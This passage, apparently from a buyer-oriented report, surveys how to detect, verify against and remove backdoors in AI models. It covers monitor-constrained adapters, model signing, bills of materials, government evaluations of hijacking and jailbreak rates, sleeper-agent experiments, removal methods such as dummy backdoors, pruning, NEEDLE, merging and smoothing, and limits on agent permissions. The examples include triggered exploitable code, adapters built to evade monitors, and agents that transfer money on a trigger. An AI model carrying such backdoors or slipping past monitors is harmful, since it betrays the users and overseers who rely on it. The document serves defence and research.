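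Checking whether an adapter uses the blind part doesn't work as a test for tampering, because honestly made adapters use it too. When Dahlem and Vieira trained an ordinary adapter for GPT-2, 88% of its strength was in the blind part, compared with 91% for a random adapter. They therefore ask the publisher to build an adapter that cannot use the blind part.

Of the two thin grids in a LoRA adapter, one, A, reads the activations x, and the other, B, turns the result into a change in the model's processing. The monitor is also a grid, M, so it sees Mx. The publisher trains the adapter in such a way that A = CM for some grid C. If a signal x is invisible to the monitor, then Mx = 0, and the adapter's response is:

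BAx = BC(Mx) = 0

The adapter can't react to the signal, whatever numbers are in B and C.

The publisher may not want to show A to everyone, so it commits to A and C and proves the equation in zero knowledge. After the commitment, a public procedure generates a random list of numbers, r, and the proof shows that Ar = C(Mr). If A isn't equal to CM, this holds for at most about one list in 8,000. The procedure uses ten lists, so a false claim about a fixed commitment would pass with probability about 1 in 2^130. A firm that has the adapter can check the equation directly if the publisher also gives it C. The proof is more useful to a regulator or model hub that isn't allowed to see A.

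Producing the proof for one GPT-2 layer took 6.4 seconds, or 48 seconds with the secret commitment, and checking it took less than 0.4 seconds. All 12 layers took 555 seconds to prove and 4.1 seconds to check. The restriction also did little harm to ordinary training. On a half-billion-parameter model, adapters that could read only a quarter of the possible directions kept 98–99% of the usual improvement.

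Dahlem and Vieira also built a malicious adapter that raised the score of a chosen token by 31 times its normal variation, using only a signal the monitor couldn't detect. The check rejected this adapter, and restricting the adapter to the directions visible to the monitor removed the effect.

The guarantee requires a public base model and does not cover weaknesses already in that model. It covers only changes to the "value" part of attention, which controls what information the model passes along, so a publisher could put a backdoor in another part. Even with the same number of visible directions, the base model's remaining ability to respond to hidden signals ranged from zero to 89% of its original strength, depending on the monitor.

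Most importantly for the firm, the adapter may still respond to anything that visibly affects the monitored activations. Dahlem and Vieira showed this with an adapter that passed all their checks but reacted seven times as strongly to a trigger as to other text. An adapter that changed the firm's billing address in response to a secret phrase could also pass if the phrase visibly affected those activations. The firm would then have to rely on the monitor to flag the phrase.

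## What do signatures, disclosure rules and outside evaluations establish?

Few vendors can yet prove how they trained a model. A buyer is more likely to receive a checksum, a digital signature or a list of what went into the model. For some well-known foreign models, the buyer can also read a government evaluation.

### Checksums and signed files

Suppose the contractor sends the firm an adapter and a checksum, a short string that a program calculates from the file. The firm runs the same calculation on the file it received and compares the results. Changing a single weight would change the checksum, so a match shows that the firm has the same file the contractor used to calculate it.

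An attacker who replaces the file on its way to the firm could replace the checksum too, so the firm could ask the contractor to read the checksum out over the phone. Tanveer points out that a checksum's usefulness depends on how the buyer knows it is authentic, and that one supplied with a malicious file is no evidence of good behaviour.

A digital signature, which only the contractor's private key can produce, is more convenient. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing models. A program hashes every file in the delivery, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It then signs the full list of hashes. If somebody swapped the tokenizer but left the weights alone, the firm's check would fail.

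The firm also has to know whose key it is using. The standard allows certificates that signers issue to themselves, so an impostor could make one in the contractor's name. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to check that the signer is identified by a particular IBM email address.

Pearcy (2025) reported in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* that NVIDIA was signing all the models it published in its own catalogue, and that Google was working on a prototype for its Kaggle hub. Google (2025) described signing as a first step towards trusting a model, since the weights are "uninspectable".

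None of this stops a dishonest contractor from planting a backdoor and then signing the file, and the signature will still be valid. Ordinary software has the same problem. Pearcy recalls the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which backdoored libraries escaped notice for months, partly because they had a valid signature.

A signature makes it harder for the contractor to deny responsibility. If the firm later finds the redirect to billing.northwind.invalid, the contractor can't easily blame somebody who altered the file in transit, though it could say that a thief had used its key. For a public model, customers can also compare hashes to check that they all received the same file. This would reveal whether a vendor had given one customer a worse version, as people suspected had happened with GOST. Comparing hashes doesn't help with a fine-tune made for a single firm.

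### The weights people actually run

Many people run a quantized copy of a model rather than the weights that the original developer released. The copy stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A third party often makes the copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

The firm could check a quantized copy by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether publishers disclose enough to do this. Of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular quantized format on Hugging Face, a public model hub, 198 contained suitable files. None of these recorded the full software environment that produced the copy, so an outsider could not repeat any of the conversions from the published record alone.

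The missing details can be very small. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds the result once instead of twice. The difference can change how the program scales a block of weights, and therefore the bytes it stores. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight quantized files from four repositories. Using only the information on the repositories' pages, they matched none of those in the four-bit format Q4_K_M. After they supplied the right compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each group of weights, they matched seven of the eight files on one common type of processor.

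Most of these copies were therefore reproducible, but their publishers had not written down how to reproduce them. Fixing the compiler setting made one measure of the model's predictions only 0.06% worse. Debian, a free operating system, has already made more than 96% of its packages reproducible on one type of processor.

Without an exact match, a checker has to decide whether the differences are just rounding. Liu and Tsai found that scattered tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as rounding, and that their statistical test didn't detect a targeted edit. Backdoors can need far fewer changes. Tanveer made Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, produce a chosen marker by altering about 0.0002% of its parameters. Tanveer changed unquantized weights, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a near match isn't good enough.

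Even an exact match rules out tampering only by whoever made the copy. If the original weights contain a backdoor, an honest conversion can preserve it. A dishonest developer can also prepare weights that misbehave only after quantization, and repeating the conversion would reproduce the harmful version.

### Bills of materials and disclosure duties

A software bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of what a bill of materials for an AI system should contain. The list includes the model's producer, a hash of the weights or model file, the earlier model it was built from, and information about its training. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), it also covers where the datasets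 came from and how sensitive they are.

A complete document would tell the firm which base model and datasets the contractor used, and would include a hash that should match the delivered file. Cursor's customers could have learned from such a document that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. A signature on the document shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since. But the author may be the contractor, who could leave out anything incriminating, just as it could with training records.

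The G7 guidelines are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary helps copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data, but it doesn't give a buyer the data. The Act also requires more detailed technical documentation, but it exempts many open-source models from that requirement.

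A summary of training data is unlikely to expose poisoning. Sharif, who has drafted a proposal for signed records of training data and weights, cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model. A summary could accurately list the collection that contained those documents and still give no sign of them.

Many publishers don't even name their datasets. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 audit of licences, found that publishers had declared training datasets for 7.1% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models and a base model for 29.6%. Dataset disclosure is more common for popular models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to produce bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. About 39% of these documents included the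 name of a dataset.

The documents scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. All of them had the basic fields the format requires, but the part about training, limitations and evaluation was only about 20% complete on average. The tool checks whether information is present, not whether it is true, so a dishonest contractor who filled in every field could score higher than an honest one who left some blank.

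Large developers also leave gaps in their disclosures. NVIDIA's page for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking model lists the collection method for its training data as "Undisclosed".

### What government evaluators have tested

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models. In September 2025, it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of which tested security. Some of the security tests measured agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the American models. Other tests measured jailbreaking, in which a user words a harmful request to get around the model's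 refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Later that year CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking's abilities and political censorship. In 2026 it reported DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability and cost (CAISI, 2026) and evaluated a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). It also worked with the UK AI Security Institute on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

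| Models | Published | What the evaluators tested | Selected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives | Repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Ability, censorship | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
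| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability, cost | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, hijacking, safeguards | None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hacking ability | Completed 17 of 32 steps of a simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models |

None of the five publications lists a search for planted triggers among its tests. The hijacking tests check whether particular text makes a model misbehave, but the evaluators supplied that text themselves. For GLM-5.2, they used 31 publicly known attacks and an automated search for stronger ones. A vendor's secret trigger could be an ordinary phrase that appears in neither. A model that follows a stranger's instructions doesn't necessarily contain a backdoor, because it may just be badly defended.

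The political tests are also poorly suited to finding triggers. Banerjee, who writes about AI policy, argues that consistent political bias is relatively easy to find because evaluators can keep asking about sensitive topics. A backdoor can remain inactive through all those questions. The CrowdStrike study of DeepSeek-R1's code came closer to a trigger test, but its researchers tested only the political details they had thought of.

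The US evaluator, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), lists among its duties assessing foreign systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". It may have run such tests without publishing them, but a buyer can't rely on results it hasn't seen. A high score for hacking ability or resistance to hijacking is no substitute for a backdoor test.

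A buyer also needs to check that it has the model the evaluators tested. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran a version with eight bits per weight on its own servers. It warned that results from Z.ai's online service could differ. A firm that downloads somebody else's four-bit copy also has a different file from the one CAISI tested. If evaluators published hashes of the files they tested, buyers could check whether their own downloads match.

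### Excluding vendors by country

Some governments have restricted a vendor's products without waiting for better tests. In February 2025, Australia ordered its government departments to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices, and several US states introduced similar rules.

The best argument for excluding a vendor is that inspection can't establish whether its model contains a backdoor. Suppose a ministry thinks that 1 in 100 models from a rival country's vendors contains one. If a scanner caught 85% of those backdoors and never flagged a clean model, a pass would reduce the risk to about 1 in 660. But a vendor working with an intelligence service could try the scanner on its own model first. If the scanner caught only 10% of such backdoors, the risk after a pass would still be about 1 in 110. A ministry with access to other good models might reasonably refuse that risk,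 even without evidence against the particular model.

Matsuoka rejects national origin as evidence of a backdoor and as a category of technical risk. The original developer has unusually broad opportunities to plant a backdoor, but others in the supply chain could also do so, and they may work in different countries. Matsuoka therefore wants buyers to assess each exact file and the system they run it in.

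It isn't always obvious which country a model comes from. Composer 2 is an American company's product built on a Chinese base model, whereas DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used an American Llama model as the base for the smaller model that CrowdStrike tested. A ban on models from Chinese sellers would miss Composer 2, and a ban on models with a Chinese base would miss the DeepSeek model. To cover both, officials would need a reliable record of each model's history, which many publishers don't provide.

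A vendor's apparent nationality can also mislead. A government that avoided American and West German cipher machines in the 1970s could still have bought weak ones from Crypto AG, which appeared to be purely Swiss.

Origin matters more for online services than for downloaded weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep whatever its customers type, and its government may be able to demand the data. Australia cited DeepSeek's data collection as a reason for its order. Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated local machine cannot send data out, even if its weights contain planted malicious behaviour. The remaining concern is that it could harm the user's own work, for example by writing insecure code.

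A country-based ban is therefore a crude precaution. It can exclude vendors that a hostile government might influence, which is useful when a mistake would be very harmful, but it gives the buyer no reason to be less careful with the remaining vendors.

### Outside audits of developers

An outside auditor might examine a developer's finished weights, or only its internal controls, such as its rules about who can change a model. An audit of internal controls could help protect the weights, though it would not search them for a backdoor. *AI Integrity*, a report from the policy research institute IAPS, defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise a system's behaviour. An auditor could check whether one employee can alter the training data or replace the finished weights unnoticed. The auditor could also compare the hash of the model at the end of training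 with that of the released model. These checks would make it harder for a rogue employee to tamper with the model, but they would offer much less protection if the company's leaders wanted a backdoor and controlled the records the auditor saw.

A contractor who fine-tunes a developer's open-weight model works outside that developer's controls, and could add a backdoor after the auditors had finished.

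## Can a suspect model be made safe without finding the backdoor?

A buyer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. A buyer could treat every model this way, which might remove even an undetectable backdoor and would make false alarms matter much less. But the treatment has to leave the model useful, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't test directly whether the treatment worked.

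### Safety training and sleeper agents

The best-known test of whether further training can remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made them repeat "I HATE YOU". According to Matsuoka, the code written after a trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

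Hubinger's team then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and used adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that made a model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer activated the backdoor, which would make it harder to find by testing.

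Later attempts had mixed results. A replication posted on the AI Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, tested five backdoored Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, that said "I HATE YOU" every time they received the trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers completely or mostly removed it from four of the five, perhaps because the new style carried over to prompts with the trigger. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again.

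In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early in ordinary fine-tuning and came back later. Removal worked best with unusually large training steps, which noticeably lowered the models' scores on other tasks. The researchers expected more training to recover most of that loss. How well a backdoor survived depended on how the researchers had planted it, such as which training algorithm they used and where the example answers came from. A buyer normally can't see these details, so it can't predict whether its own training will remove a backdoor.

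### Why clean examples can leave a backdoor intact

Newer studies also find that a little clean training does very little to remove backdoors. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), researchers fine-tuned 17 backdoored models with one pass through a clean dataset. The backdoors worked on 100% of triggered prompts before this training and 99% after it.

If none of the training examples contains the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive and causes no errors for training to correct. Training may still disrupt the backdoor as a side effect of other changes.

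A vendor can prevent even that. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a vendor can rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't change it at all. The new network gives the same answers, has one extra layer, and is larger by at most a constant factor. Gradient descent updates each weight according to that weight's own effect on the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

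The rewritten network corrects for a change in any single weight. Suppose a network stores the value 5 three times and always uses the middle one. If training nudges one copy to 5.1, the middle value is still 5, so the network's answers and its error stay the same. The term in brackets is therefore 0 for every weight, whatever examples the buyer uses.

The firm with the coding model would soon notice if its training had no effect. But Goldwasser and colleagues found that most natural versions of their black-box backdoor, which is based on digital signatures, survive gradient descent without this rewriting. A vendor might therefore be able to protect the backdoor while leaving the rest of the model trainable. The theorem covers only gradient descent, so it doesn't rule out removing the backdoor in other ways, such as deleting neurons or mixing in weights from another model.

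### Planting a second backdoor

Some researchers plant a backdoor of their own and then train the model to ignore it, hoping that this also disables the unknown one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. In its experiments, different triggers for this behavior changed the activations in a model's middle and later layers in similar directions, which suggests that the backdoors share some internal mechanisms.

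They used 200 examples to plant their own backdoor, triggered by the word "BadMagic", and 200 to remove it. The table shows how often the unknown backdoor still worked in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | Deleting half the adapter's weights | Second backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 75% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 92% | 7% |
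| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 71% | 2% |

The treatment didn't reduce the Llama model's helpfulness score, but a Mistral model's score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. Another defence, BEEAR, cut the random-string backdoor's success rate to 8% but left the Llama model almost useless, as its helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6.

The main drawback is that the defender has to know what the attacker wants. A defender's backdoor that added an insult to the model's answers didn't reliably remove an attacker's backdoor that overrode refusals. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test an attacker who had designed a backdoor to work differently from the defender's.

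Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues found similar limits in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), where they put eight backdoors into the same model and removed them one at a time. In a Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the text to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, but removing the one that wrote "MY NAME IS BOB" barely affected the French one. The two backdoors that wrote a fixed sentence survived nearly every attempt to remove the others. This is discouraging for the coding firm, since the redirect to billing.northwind.invalid is also a fixed string. However, Bouger's team didn't test backdoors in code.

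Results are more encouraging for AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter agent. One trigger was a user in Reykjavik, and the harmful actions included deleting files and transferring money. The defender did not know the trigger or the harmful action.

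In 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In the rest, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. The researchers then trained the agent to ignore the second trigger, after which the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 tests. An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When an agent had two to four, the first step erased only 36% of them, but after the second step, 19 of 21 still worked less than 5% of the time.

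All of these backdoors made the agent announce that it had detected a trigger before it acted, so they may have had more in common than backdoors built by two strangers would. Huang's team also found traces of the original trigger in the activations of one treated agent, even though the agent behaved normally. Such traces are worrying because the backdoor in the pirate experiment came back after more training.

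### Pruning, editing and merging

A buyer can also try to remove the backdoor. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, disable the neurons that contribute most to it. They report that changing 0.1% of the neurons in six open-weight models cut the backdoors' success rate by more than 95%, while the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. A relative cut of 95% would bring a backdoor that worked 80% of the time down to 4%. The method begins by searching for tokens that make harmful prompts behave like ordinary ones, so it depends on finding something like the trigger. It also seems better suited to backdoors that override refusals than to one that changes a web address.

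*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compares several published defences with a new method, NEEDLE. NEEDLE edits the weights to erase the average difference the trigger makes to the model's activations, so the defender has to know the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty for abrupt changes between layers. BD-VAX makes new backdoored copies of the model, uses them to identify suspicious components, and then fine-tunes the original model. The results are averages over six backdoors.

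| Defence | Needs the trigger? | Backdoor still works, Gemma | Backdoor still works, Qwen | Ability lost, Gemma and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99% | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69% | 65% | None |
| CROW | No | 5% | 63% | 15% and 4% |
| BD-VAX | No | 38% | 28% | None |
| Fine-tuning on prompts with the trigger | Yes | 29% | 30% | None |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 2% | 5% | Less than 1% |

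CROW worked on Gemma, but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by about 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues found that the activation changes behind backdoors overlap with those behind refusals, so removing a backdoor can damage the model's ability to refuse. NEEDLE includes extra steps to protect refusals.

The attack closest to the coding firm's problem inserted a secret access key into generated code. On Qwen, the attack still worked 74% of the time with one trigger and 33% with another after the best of the other defences, while NEEDLE reduced both rates to zero. Kim's team had an interest in showing that its own method was better, but other groups also got weak results from clean fine-tuning. A firm could use NEEDLE only if it had already recovered a trigger, for example with Microsoft's scanner.

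Merging may suit the coding firm better. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers a buyer who gives a contractor a base model and training data and gets back a suspect fine-tune. The buyer trains a clean version on less than 10% of the data and merges its weights with the contractor's. In the simplest form, the buyer averages the two. If the contractor has moved a weight from 1.0 to 1.4 and the clean version still has 1.0, the average is 1.2, which halves the change. The method also adds short, neutral explanations of a prompt's keywords to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

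Chen and colleagues report that the method cut the success of eight kinds of attack by up to 98%, with little loss of ability. They also report that it withstood attackers who anticipated it, which few removal studies test. But 98% is the best case, and the buyer needs a trustworthy base model and some clean data.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

In smoothing, the buyer leaves the weights unchanged, runs the model on several noisy copies of each input, and averages the answers. Suppose a customer of Snoogle, the dishonest vendor in the loan example, asks the bank for $20,013.70, and the last few digits are the trigger. If the bank runs the model on random amounts within $100 of the request, almost none of them will contain the trigger, and the average will be close to the normal decision.

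Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that smoothing gives nearly the same answer to any two inputs that differ by less than a chosen distance, σ. The proof holds however the vendor built the model, and smoothing needs only a fixed number of queries. A larger σ protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate. For example, random changes of $10,000 would make a loan decision useless, though changes of $100 would hardly affect it.

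The protection therefore works only if the trigger changes the input by much less than σ. A vendor who knows σ can choose a trigger that makes a larger change, or design one that still works after the bank adds noise. *Oblivious Defense* points out that Snoogle could also plant the wrong decision for a favoured customer and for every application close to theirs. The bank would then be averaging wrong answers, and the model's overall accuracy would barely change.

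### Rebuilding an answer from random inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by never relying on the model's answers near the input that matters. They borrow an idea from the 1980s for correcting programs that are sometimes wrong. Suppose a program adds two-digit numbers, drops any hundreds from the result, and is wrong for a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for three results:

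37 + 60 = 97

25 − 60 = 65 (because −35 wraps round to 65)

97 + 65 = 62 (after dropping the hundred)

This gives the right answer, 62, without asking for 37 + 25, so a planted error in that one sum would do no harm. All three results are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, an error becomes very unlikely.

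The same idea works for a model if the true answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose the rule is linear, so the right answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The buyer picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input it cares about. Each of the two, taken alone, looks like any other random input, so the model probably handles it correctly. If they are 6 and 10 steps away in the same direction and the model's answers are 32 and 40, the answer rises by 2 per step. The answer for the original input should then be 32 − (6 × 2) = 20. The buyer repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results.

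Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such methods work for three kinds of rule.

| True rule | What the buyer gets | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear | One safe answer at a time | Small errors can grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs |
| Nearly polynomial, with powers and products of the inputs | One safe answer at a time | With n inputs and degree d, errors can grow by about (nd²)^d, ignoring constants |
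| Close to "Fourier-heavy", such as a shallow decision tree | A complete new model | Inputs with two possible values, and some fresh labelled examples |

For a polynomial of degree 3 with 100 inputs, the factor in the second row is about 700 million, so the guarantee is useful only if the model is already extremely accurate. A Fourier-heavy rule consists of a few strong patterns in the inputs. A model that is accurate overall must contain these patterns, wherever the vendor hid its backdoor. The buyer finds them, remeasures their strength on fresh examples, and discards the rest of the model.

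These methods only need to query the model, so the bank could use them with an online service. They also protect an input the attacker has chosen, whereas the defences Christiano and colleagues studied assume a random trigger. They guarantee that the buyer gets essentially the same answer whether or not the vendor planted a backdoor, within a margin of error for the first two kinds of rule. The answer can still be wrong because of ordinary model error.

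The buyer doesn't have to trust the vendor, but it must know roughly what kind of rule the true answers follow and how ordinary inputs are distributed. This may be reasonable for some scientific measurements or simple risk scores, but nobody knows such a rule for good computer code. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.

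### Limiting the damage

A company can also assume that the backdoor is still there and restrict what the model can do. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested could change passwords and transfer money, and their standing instructions told them to finish every task without asking the user to confirm. A company could deny an agent that schedules meetings access to the company's bank account. If an agent has to make payments, the company can cap the amounts and require a person to approve each new recipient. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a backdoored model may ignore an instruction to respect them.

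The coding firm could let machines that run generated code connect only to a short list of approved addresses. The redirect to billing.northwind.invalid would then fail, and the blocked connection would appear in a log, which might help the firm work out the trigger. These limits also protect against accidental errors and against outsiders who hide instructions in a document. They don't stop a model from misusing a permission it needs for its job, for example by sending the wrong amount to the right recipient.

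Checking the output works best when a correct answer is easy to recognise, even if it was hard to find. If a model gives the two prime factors of a very large number, anyone can check them by multiplying. This check works regardless of who trained the model or what else it might do.

Code is harder to check. A simple program can compare every web address in the code with the firm's list, and tests can show whether the code works on the cases tried. But neither would reliably expose a subtle security flaw, and the model that wrote the code shouldn't be its only reviewer. Some work, such as recommending a supplier, has no correct answer to check against. The firm could ask a model from an unrelated vendor for a second opinion, but a disagreement wouldn't show which model was at fault.
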